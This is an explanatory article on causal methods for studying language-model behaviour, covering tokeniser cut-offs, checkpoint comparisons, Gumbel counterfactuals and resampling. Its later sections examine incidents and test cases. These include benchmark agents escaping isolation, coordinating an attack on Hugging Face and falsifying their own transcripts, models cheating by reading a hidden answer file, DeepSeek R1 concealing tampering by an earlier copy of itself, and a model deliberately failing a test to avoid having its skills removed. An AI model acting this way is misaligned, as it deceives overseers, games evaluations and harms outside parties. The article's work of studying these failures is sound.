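Y = a + b × rank + ψ × W

where Y is a string's average log-probability and W is 1 if the string has its own token and 0 otherwise. The jump, ψ, is the estimated effect. The rank term matters because rarer strings may be harder to predict anyway. If log-probability fell by 0.1 for every 1,000 ranks, and the two groups' average ranks were 5,000 apart, a simple comparison would show a difference of 0.5 even if tokens had no effect.

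In a model with 57 million parameters, excluding word embeddings, the estimated log-probability of a string at the cut-off was −7.72 if it had its own token and −10.60 if it did not. This effect of 2.88 means that having a token made the string about 18 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1, which made the string about 2.7 times as probable. A model that predicted text perfectly would show no effect, but in these models the effect grew during training after an early drop. The estimate was unstable with fewer than 500 strings in the window and became stable with at least 1,000 on each side.

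The design assumes *continuity*: nothing except the token itself makes the outcome jump at the cut-off. This is plausible because developers set the vocabulary size in advance. It would be less plausible if a developer had inspected the list and stopped where the candidates turned into useless fragments. The researcher also has to know which tokens would have come next. Developers of open models rarely publish that list, so Lesci and colleagues trained their own models, though they still avoided training a pair for every token.

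The estimate applies to strings near the cut-off. Lesci and colleagues think it may extend further, because the fitted lines were almost flat within the window. However, it may not hold for very common strings. The effect they found was similar with vocabularies of 32,000 and 128,000 but weaker with a vocabulary of 8,000, where the strings at the cut-off are more frequent.

### Limits of a single run

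Both designs compare parts of one model that share the same parameters, so treating one case can change the outcome for another. König and colleagues identify this *interference* as a central threat to such designs, and one that researchers have discussed little. Suppose that in the invented example, training on the batch also caused 1 point of the held-out passages' 5-point gain. Without the batch, both sets would have risen by 4, so the effect would be 8 − 4 = 4 and the estimate of 3 would be too low. The tokeniser design has a similar problem, because leaving "hello" out of the vocabulary gives the model extra practice with "he" and "llo", which other words also contain.

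Some evidence suggests that interference occurs. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) planted secret codes in the data used to fine-tune a four-billion-parameter model. Reordering some other planted examples changed how strongly the model memorised 64 codes whose positions stayed the same, although this was a single training run. Interference matters even more for studies such as *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which places many experiments in one pretraining run to save computing power. The researchers choose what to insert, so they can randomise it, but this doesn't stop one experiment from affecting another.

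The designs also need a separate outcome for each case, such as the log-probability of each passage or string. Blackmail has no such link to individual documents. A researcher who wanted to know whether science fiction made Claude more likely to blackmail an engineer could not compare a blackmail rate for the stories in the training data with one for held-out stories, because neither set would have its own rate.

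Even when these designs work, they estimate average effects, not the effect of a single example, which leave-one-out effects and influence functions are meant to capture. Neither design supports a detailed pathway claim. The tokenisation result doesn't show which layers or heads lower the probability of a split word, and the memorisation result doesn't show where the model stores a passage.

### Training dates and other comparisons

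The date a model's training data ends is another possible cut-off. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) used it to study contamination, the presence of test questions in training data. It compared how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did on programming problems published before and after their cut-off dates. The comparison is fair only if the earlier and later problems are otherwise alike.

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's forecasts for periods before and after its reported training cut-off. The scores were 0.744 and 0.728, respectively, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from −0.053 to 0.085. The periods also differed in the number of papers and possibly in the difficulty of the topics, so, according to the paper, this interval can't put limits on the effect of contamination.

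Some natural experiments lack an unexposed comparison group. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 12 models and 11 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, every model's training data ended after the benchmark's release, so no model could serve as an uncontaminated reference. A stable association appeared only with a benchmark released in the middle of the range of the models' training cut-off dates, where exposed and unexposed models of similar ability could be compared.

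Difference-in-differences can also compare kinds of model. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) measured how much the grammatical accuracy of standard models and of models that reuse their layers changed when training moved from text alone to text with images. The new training data also contained different text. Subtracting one change from the other removes any effect of the new text that both kinds of model share, but if the new text affects one kind more, that difference stays in the result.

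An *instrumental variable* handles unmeasured confounders differently. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023), a survey, defines it as a variable that is associated with the treatment and influences the outcome only through the treatment. A random fault in a web crawler could serve as one. If the fault removed an average of four documents about each affected fact, and accuracy on those facts was 2 percentage points lower, the estimated effect of each document would be 2/4 = 0.5 points. This estimate assumes that the fault affected accuracy only by removing those documents. Few or no published studies seem to use an instrument to estimate the effect of training data.

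### Before and after a checkpoint

Comparing two checkpoints is easier than any of these designs but gives much weaker evidence about causes. Suppose a model refuses 20 per cent of harmful requests at one checkpoint and 35 per cent at the next, and the training data in between included safety advice. The model also trained on other data in that period, its learning rate may have changed, and it may have become better at understanding requests. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that different models pass through similar phases as they train, so some of the increase might have come from further training on almost any text.

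The difference may also be a fluctuation. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether first training a model on an artificial language improved its grammar. At one checkpoint, a 500-million-parameter model trained this way was ahead by 2.93 percentage points. Averaged over six checkpoints, it was behind by 0.28 points, and it led at only two of them. Averaging smooths out such fluctuations but doesn't replace new training runs, because checkpoints from one run are not independent replicates (*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, 2026).

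Repeated training runs can produce considerably different models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared the jailbreak templates that worked best on each model. The best template was the same for 67 per cent of pairs of models that shared a pretraining run but differed in the random seed for post-training, and for 27 per cent of pairs with separate pretraining runs on the same kind of data.

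Interventions can narrow down what changed between checkpoints. If a later checkpoint solves more problems, it may write better reasoning or use its reasoning better. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) separated these possibilities by giving each of two checkpoints the other's reasoning for 100 addition problems. The reasoning text clearly affected the answers, but there was no reliable evidence that further post-training had changed how the model responded to the source of the reasoning.

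A component's role can also reverse during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested this on the year task by patching in early-layer activations from a prompt with a different starting year. In a one-billion-parameter model, the patch raised the score by 0.319 at step 1,000 and lowered it by 0.733 at the end of training. Researchers therefore can't assume that an ablation or patching result holds at another checkpoint.

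A researcher can isolate the effect of data between two checkpoints by returning to the first and repeating that stretch of training with a single change. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, did this with two OLMo 2 models, with one and seven billion parameters. They chose facts that a model had just learned, replaced the documents in the preceding stretch that mentioned both the subject of the fact and the answer, and retrained for 150 or 500 steps. They ran each version five times because even exact repeats gave different results, which they attribute to noise from dividing the work among processors.

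Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, but remained 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the edits had not simply damaged the model. Replacing every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer stopped the models from learning the facts at all, but this changed 17 to 44 per cent of the documents. Documents that mention both, which Kandpal and colleagues had counted, therefore account for only part of how these models learned the facts. Earlier documents and documents that connect the subject and the answer indirectly may also have contributed. The experiment covers only short stretches near the start of training, and a model that failed to learn a fact then might still have learned it later.

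## Investigating a single incident

Suppose an AI agent, a model that acts by running commands and using software tools, deletes a customer's files. The research designs covered so far could show what raises the rate of such deletions, but the customer wants to know what caused this one. A general result narrows the possible causes but usually does not show which one was responsible.

Suppose a line in the system prompt raises the deletion rate from 10 to 30 per cent (invented figures). Of 100 runs with the line, 30 end in a deletion, and 10 would have done so without it. The line therefore made the difference in at least 20 of the 30 deletions. It may have made the difference in all 30, if the 10 runs that would have ended in a deletion without the line are all among the other 70. The chance that a given deletion depended on the line is between 67 and 100 per cent, and it is 67 per cent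 if the line never prevents a deletion.

### The "but for" test

Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened *but for* the defendant's act. This test applies Lewis's dependence to a single event, and it fails when either of two causes would have been enough, as in the OR gate. For example, the system prompt might tell an agent to free up disk space while the user asks it to clear out old folders. If either instruction alone would have led to the deletion, then under the test neither counts as a cause. An investigator has to remove both together to see that they mattered.

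The test also counts too many factors as causes. The deletion would not have happened without the model's training, the agent's permission to delete files, or the customer's decision to use the agent. Surprising behaviour rarely has one cause, because the data, training goal, architecture, surrounding system and context all interact, according to *Why Do AI Systems Misbehave?*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Investigators choose which of these causes to report partly based on what someone could have done differently.

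### Why a rerun is not a counterfactual

A language model usually picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. Someone who deletes the suspect line and runs the agent again therefore changes both the prompt and the random draws. If the agent leaves the files alone this time, the cause may be the new draws rather than the deletion.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) separates the two changes. It describes sampling as adding a random number to each word's logit and choosing the word with the highest total. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a draw below x is e^(−e^(−x)), each word is chosen with exactly the probability the model ordinarily gives it. All the randomness is in the draws, so a researcher can keep them fixed and change only the model.

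Suppose a reply can begin with "Sorry" or "Sure", and an intervention raises the logit of "Sorry" from 1 to 2.

| | "Sorry" | "Sure" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.2 | 1.5 | |
| Score in the original model | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 | "Sure" |
| Score after the intervention, same draws | 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 | "Sorry" |

With these draws, the intervention would have changed the reply. Usually nobody has recorded the draws, but the text reveals something about them. If the original model wrote "Sure", the draw for "Sure" must have beaten the draw for "Sorry" by more than 1. Ravfogel and colleagues use this kind of information to generate draws that fit the observed text, a procedure called *hindsight Gumbel sampling*. At each word position:

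1. They draw a total score for the word that the model actually wrote, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the sum of e^logit over the whole vocabulary.
2. They draw a total score for every other word from its own shifted distribution, cut off so that it can't exceed the winner's score.
3. They subtract the original logits, which leaves the random draws.
4. They add these draws to the altered model's logits and take the word with the highest score.

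In the example, 56 per cent of the draws that could have produced the original "Sure" produce "Sorry" after the intervention. New runs of the altered model, with new draws, would give "Sorry" 88 per cent of the time. The figures differ because a run that produced "Sure" probably had draws that favoured "Sure". If the original reply had been "Sorry", reusing its draws would give "Sorry" every time, because the intervention only makes "Sorry" more likely.

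### The answer depends on the sampler

The 56 per cent relies on an assumption about how the model samples. Suppose a model can comply with a request, ask a question or refuse, and an intervention changes the probabilities as follows:

| | Comply | Ask a question | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After | 20% | 30% | 50% |

In the original run, the model asked a question. Under the Gumbel method, there is a 77 per cent chance that it would still have asked one, and otherwise it would have refused. Suppose instead that the software draws one number between 0 and 1. Before the intervention, the model complies if the number is below 0.5, asks a question if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and refuses if it is higher. After the intervention, the boundaries move to 0.2 and 0.5. Every number that led to a question now leads to a refusal, so the model would certainly have refused.

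Both samplers produce exactly the rates in the table, so an experiment that measures only rates can't show which counterfactual is right. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and defend their choice on grounds of simplicity and precedent, since the psychologist Louis Thurstone used a similar model of human choice in 1927. The developer of a deployed model can look up how the software samples, and doesn't need to infer anything if it has also saved the random draws.

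### Side effects of common interventions

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to check whether interventions meant to change one thing also change other text. For each intervention, they took the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, had GPT2-XL or LLaMA3-8b continue each opening for up to 25 tokens, and generated the counterfactual continuation from an altered version of the same model.

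The most precise intervention was MEMIT, which edits a stored fact by changing a few of the model's weights. Even after edits that moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome or koalas from Australia to New Zealand, the counterfactual sentences differed from the originals by an edit distance of 10 to 15 per cent. Steering the model for honesty or gender and training it to follow instructions changed the sentences more. For example, after instruction training, a sentence about an Egyptian weightlifter became one about an Egyptian squash player.

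On 75 sentences that did place the Louvre in Paris, the edit often changed too little or too much. The museum was still in Paris in 45.4 per cent of the counterfactuals. In one of the others, the edit changed the founder and date as well as the city, turning a sentence about the museum's founding by Bernard le Gendre in 1308 into one about its founding in Rome by Pope Hadrian in 1108.

These distances probably overstate how much of the model an intervention disturbs. One different word changes the context for every later word, as Ravfogel and colleagues point out. The method also ties each draw to a word position, so inserting a single word misaligns every later draw with the original sentence. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) instead uses the recovered draws to adjust how closely a new text resembles an existing one.

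### Resampling from a fixed point

A simpler method keeps the text up to some point, samples many continuations and counts how many contain the behaviour. This estimates how likely the behaviour was once the model had written that much. Aditya and Gerson used this method in *Why Did My Model Do That?* on a task in which Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model, had to find a secret number. The model could query a program whose hints were right only 70 per cent of the time, but the program's code revealed which file held the number. The model cheated by reading that file in 76.8 per cent of runs.

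Aditya and Gerson took one run in which cheating seemed likely from the start and one in which it didn't, and resampled each from every tenth paragraph of the reasoning. The cheating rate stayed high throughout the first run but was near zero by paragraph 30 of the second. They also tried a newer model, Kimi K2.5, which had cheated in only 6 of 99 runs. When they kept just the first paragraph of one of those six runs and resampled the rest, the model cheated in 25 of 29 continuations.

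That paragraph clearly made cheating much more likely, though the test doesn't show which part of it had this effect. Aditya and Gerson suspect its discussion of the task's rules and setup. In Kimi K2 Thinking, runs with more of this discussion in the first ten paragraphs ended in cheating more often, but this association doesn't show that the discussion caused the cheating.

Resampling gives the probability of the behaviour over fresh random draws, like the 88 per cent in the "Sorry" example, whereas the Gumbel method estimates what would have happened with the same random draws. A developer who wants to prevent the next incident needs the resampling figure. Resampling can miss a cause if the researcher changes the prompt but keeps too much of the agent's original output. For example, if a line in the prompt led the agent to write a plan for deleting files, and the researcher removes the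 line but keeps the plan, most of the line's influence remains.

### Grok's posts in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. On 12 July, xAI publicly blamed an update to the code around the model. It said the update had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok susceptible to extremist views in users' posts.

The company reported that it had run several ablations on Grok's instructions and identified three lines as responsible. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending politically correct people. Another told it to match the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. A third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

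The posts and the timing of the update are observations, and xAI tested the effect of the lines. It inferred how they worked, concluding that they led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to reinforce hateful views already present in a thread. xAI's statement didn't include refusal or error rates, the number of runs or a list of test posts, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect was or whether any one line was enough to cause it.

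xAI also stressed that the update was independent of the underlying language model. That describes where the change was made, but it doesn't clear the model. Another model might have followed the same three lines without praising Hitler, in which case the prompt and the model's training would both pass the "but for" test.

### GPT-4o's flattery in spring 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger or impulsive plans. In a post on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

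Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It inferred afterwards that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably added to the sycophancy, since users can prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI had seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

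Going back to the earlier model undid every change at once, so it can show that the update mattered but not which changes were responsible. Any one of the three changes might have been enough, or all three might have been needed. Separating their effects would take eight versions of the model, one for each combination of changes. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but its post reported no such comparison.

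### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to obtain a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

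OpenAI at first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they judged instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

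Their argument rests on the fact that the agents already knew how to generate the flags, having worked it out within hours of setting up a shared message board. But the agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way, so information about the scorer was more useful to them than answers. Many were also confident that their own task was impossible. The belief about the scorer was false, because OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not include this check.

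#### Records without experiments

Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought. To check how complete this material was, they looked for the actions that had produced 100 randomly chosen messages. They estimate that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. They therefore have good evidence for the order of events and for the claim that the attack grew out of a joint project to deceive the scorer.

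The motive is inferred from what the agents wrote. One could test it by telling the same agents that the scorer checks only the flag and seeing whether they stop focusing on Hugging Face. But about 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an internal model that OpenAI had since deactivated, and the investigators couldn't query it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that the investigators seemed unable to run any ablation experiments.

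The same gap affects claims about the benchmark's role. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the specified way. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents who began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, and another commenter called the benchmark a significant cause in itself. Both claims are reasonable, but nobody has compared these agents with identical ones given only solvable tasks. It is also unclear why so many agents joined in. The investigators found that the agents were generally inclined to help peers, but a researcher they interviewed noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some settings, so the agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

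One detail resembles the example of Suzy and Billy's rocks. A single agent founded the message board that most of the others used, so its action was clearly part of how the attack came about. But other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, so the agents would probably have found a way to coordinate without the founder.

#### How far the records can be trusted

Some agents had tampered with the records of their own actions, leaving falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts. The falsifications that investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but investigators could not rule out better-hidden cases. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their chains of thought, which is some reason to trust what they wrote there about their aims.

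There was too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent of the agents. The model once missed a large amount of data, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made their account of the agents' reasoning too charitable. They noticed no deliberate deception but weren't confident they would have caught it.

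OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Some commenters argued that the report can't count as independent. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, which METR regards as central to such investigations, according to The Decoder.

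### Practising on models that researchers can rerun

*Model incrimination* is the attempt to find out whether a model took a suspicious action out of bad intent or for a harmless reason, such as confusion. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, offers six simulated settings for practising this. Aditya and Gerson's post covers four cases, each of which they could repeat as often as they liked with an altered prompt. The table shows one alteration for each case.

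| Model and behaviour | Change to the prompt or setting | Rate of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 warns investors about a company's work | The company tracks vehicles instead of an ethnic minority | 65% → 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 conceals that someone tampered with a test | The culprit is a developer instead of an earlier copy of R1 | 46.9% → 7.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking reads the file with the secret number | The program's hints are always right | 76.8% → 8.1% |
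| DeepSeek R1 deliberately fails an arithmetic test | The text makes clear that the user doesn't want this | 60.5% → 4.2% |

#### The investor email

Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding email for a company whose main client used the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Removing the ethical problem had about three times the effect of any other single change. By the reasoning used for the deleted files, the problem made the difference in at least 30 of every 65 warnings (46 per cent), and possibly in all of them. Aditya and Gerson can therefore say what mattered most in general, but not why the model sent a particular warning.

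They also found a cause whose effect they could detect only after removing others. Moving the company's client from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate only from 65 to 59 per cent, which was within the noise. After they had removed several other reasons for concern, including signs that the email misrepresented the company, the same change lowered it from 19 to 3 per cent.

How often the model gave a warning also depended on the recipient. It gave one in 88 per cent of emails to the company's board, 65 per cent to investors, 29 per cent to a reporter and 11 per cent to landlords. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the model was trying to protect people with money at stake. That explanation fits these rates better than a general wish to expose wrongdoing.

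The model's own explanations were a poor guide to the size of each effect. When it had to justify its edits, it cited protecting investors in 100 per cent of cases, the law in 97 per cent and ethics in 84 per cent, although removing the ethical problem had the largest effect. In its automated investigations of model behaviour, Anthropic similarly bases its evaluations on whether specific edits to the prompt change what the model does, and doesn't treat the written explanations as ground truth.

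#### Loyalty or confusion

In the tampering case, R1 found a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted making a test too easy in order to keep AI out of autonomous weapons. R1 then had to report anything suspicious. When the note said instead that the copy had done it for fun, R1 concealed the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs, so it understood the question. Other models' concealment rates fell by at most half when the culprit was a developer rather than an earlier copy. Aditya and Gerson infer that R1 concealed the tampering to be consistent with its earlier self.

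R1 might instead have found a note from an earlier copy of itself more believable. Aditya and Gerson reject this because R1 expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2 and 16.6 per cent), though a model can doubt something without writing it down. They also repeatedly resampled the reasoning to remove sentences about the earlier copy, which lowered concealment to 33.0 per cent.

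Their sentence-by-sentence test is weaker. For each sentence in two runs, they sampled 50 continuations from before it and 50 from after it, and the largest increase in concealment was 20.7 percentage points. With samples of that size, each difference has a standard error of up to 10 points, so the largest of many could be that big by chance.

Confusion about what the user wanted is a better-supported explanation than self-protection for why R1 failed on purpose in the arithmetic test. Its documentation stated that developers would remove its skills instead of deploying it if it scored above 50 per cent, so failing on purpose appears self-protective. But R1's reasoning showed confusion about what the user wanted, and clarifying this nearly eliminated the behaviour in R1 and reduced its rate from 31.6 per cent to zero in OpenAI's o3. One of the clarifications also made the documentation longer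 and removed a sentence about deployment, which could have made the threat less noticeable. The published example of R1's reasoning is also ambiguous because it includes the remark that the goal is to be deployed. Aditya and Gerson are less sure that confusion explains o3's behaviour because they couldn't read its full reasoning.

#### Objections in the comments

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Why Did My Model Do That?* objected to the search for motives. In the secret-number case, the first few paragraphs largely determined whether the model would cheat, and those paragraphs varied by chance. On this view, the model fell at random into a style of reasoning that constrained everything that followed, and it never decided to cheat.

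The objection is fair for a single run, where the model cheated partly because of which tokens happened to be sampled early. Chance doesn't explain why Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in 76.8 per cent of runs and Kimi K2.5 in 6 per cent, or why accurate hints nearly stopped the cheating. Chance affects which path a run takes, but the model and the prompt determine how likely each path is. Whether this stable tendency counts as a motive depends partly on how "motive" is defined.

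Other comments concerned evaluation awareness. Aditya and Gerson had found that Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not it mentioned a possible test, but it might have recognised the test every time without mentioning it. One reply pointed out that the model mentioned a test in about 7 per cent of runs with the investor email and about 25 per cent in a blackmail scenario, which would be odd if it always recognised both. Another suggested that a model may discuss whether it is being tested more often when a scenario is realistic, because an obvious test needs no discussion. If so, a model that rarely mentions a test may either not suspect one or be certain of one.
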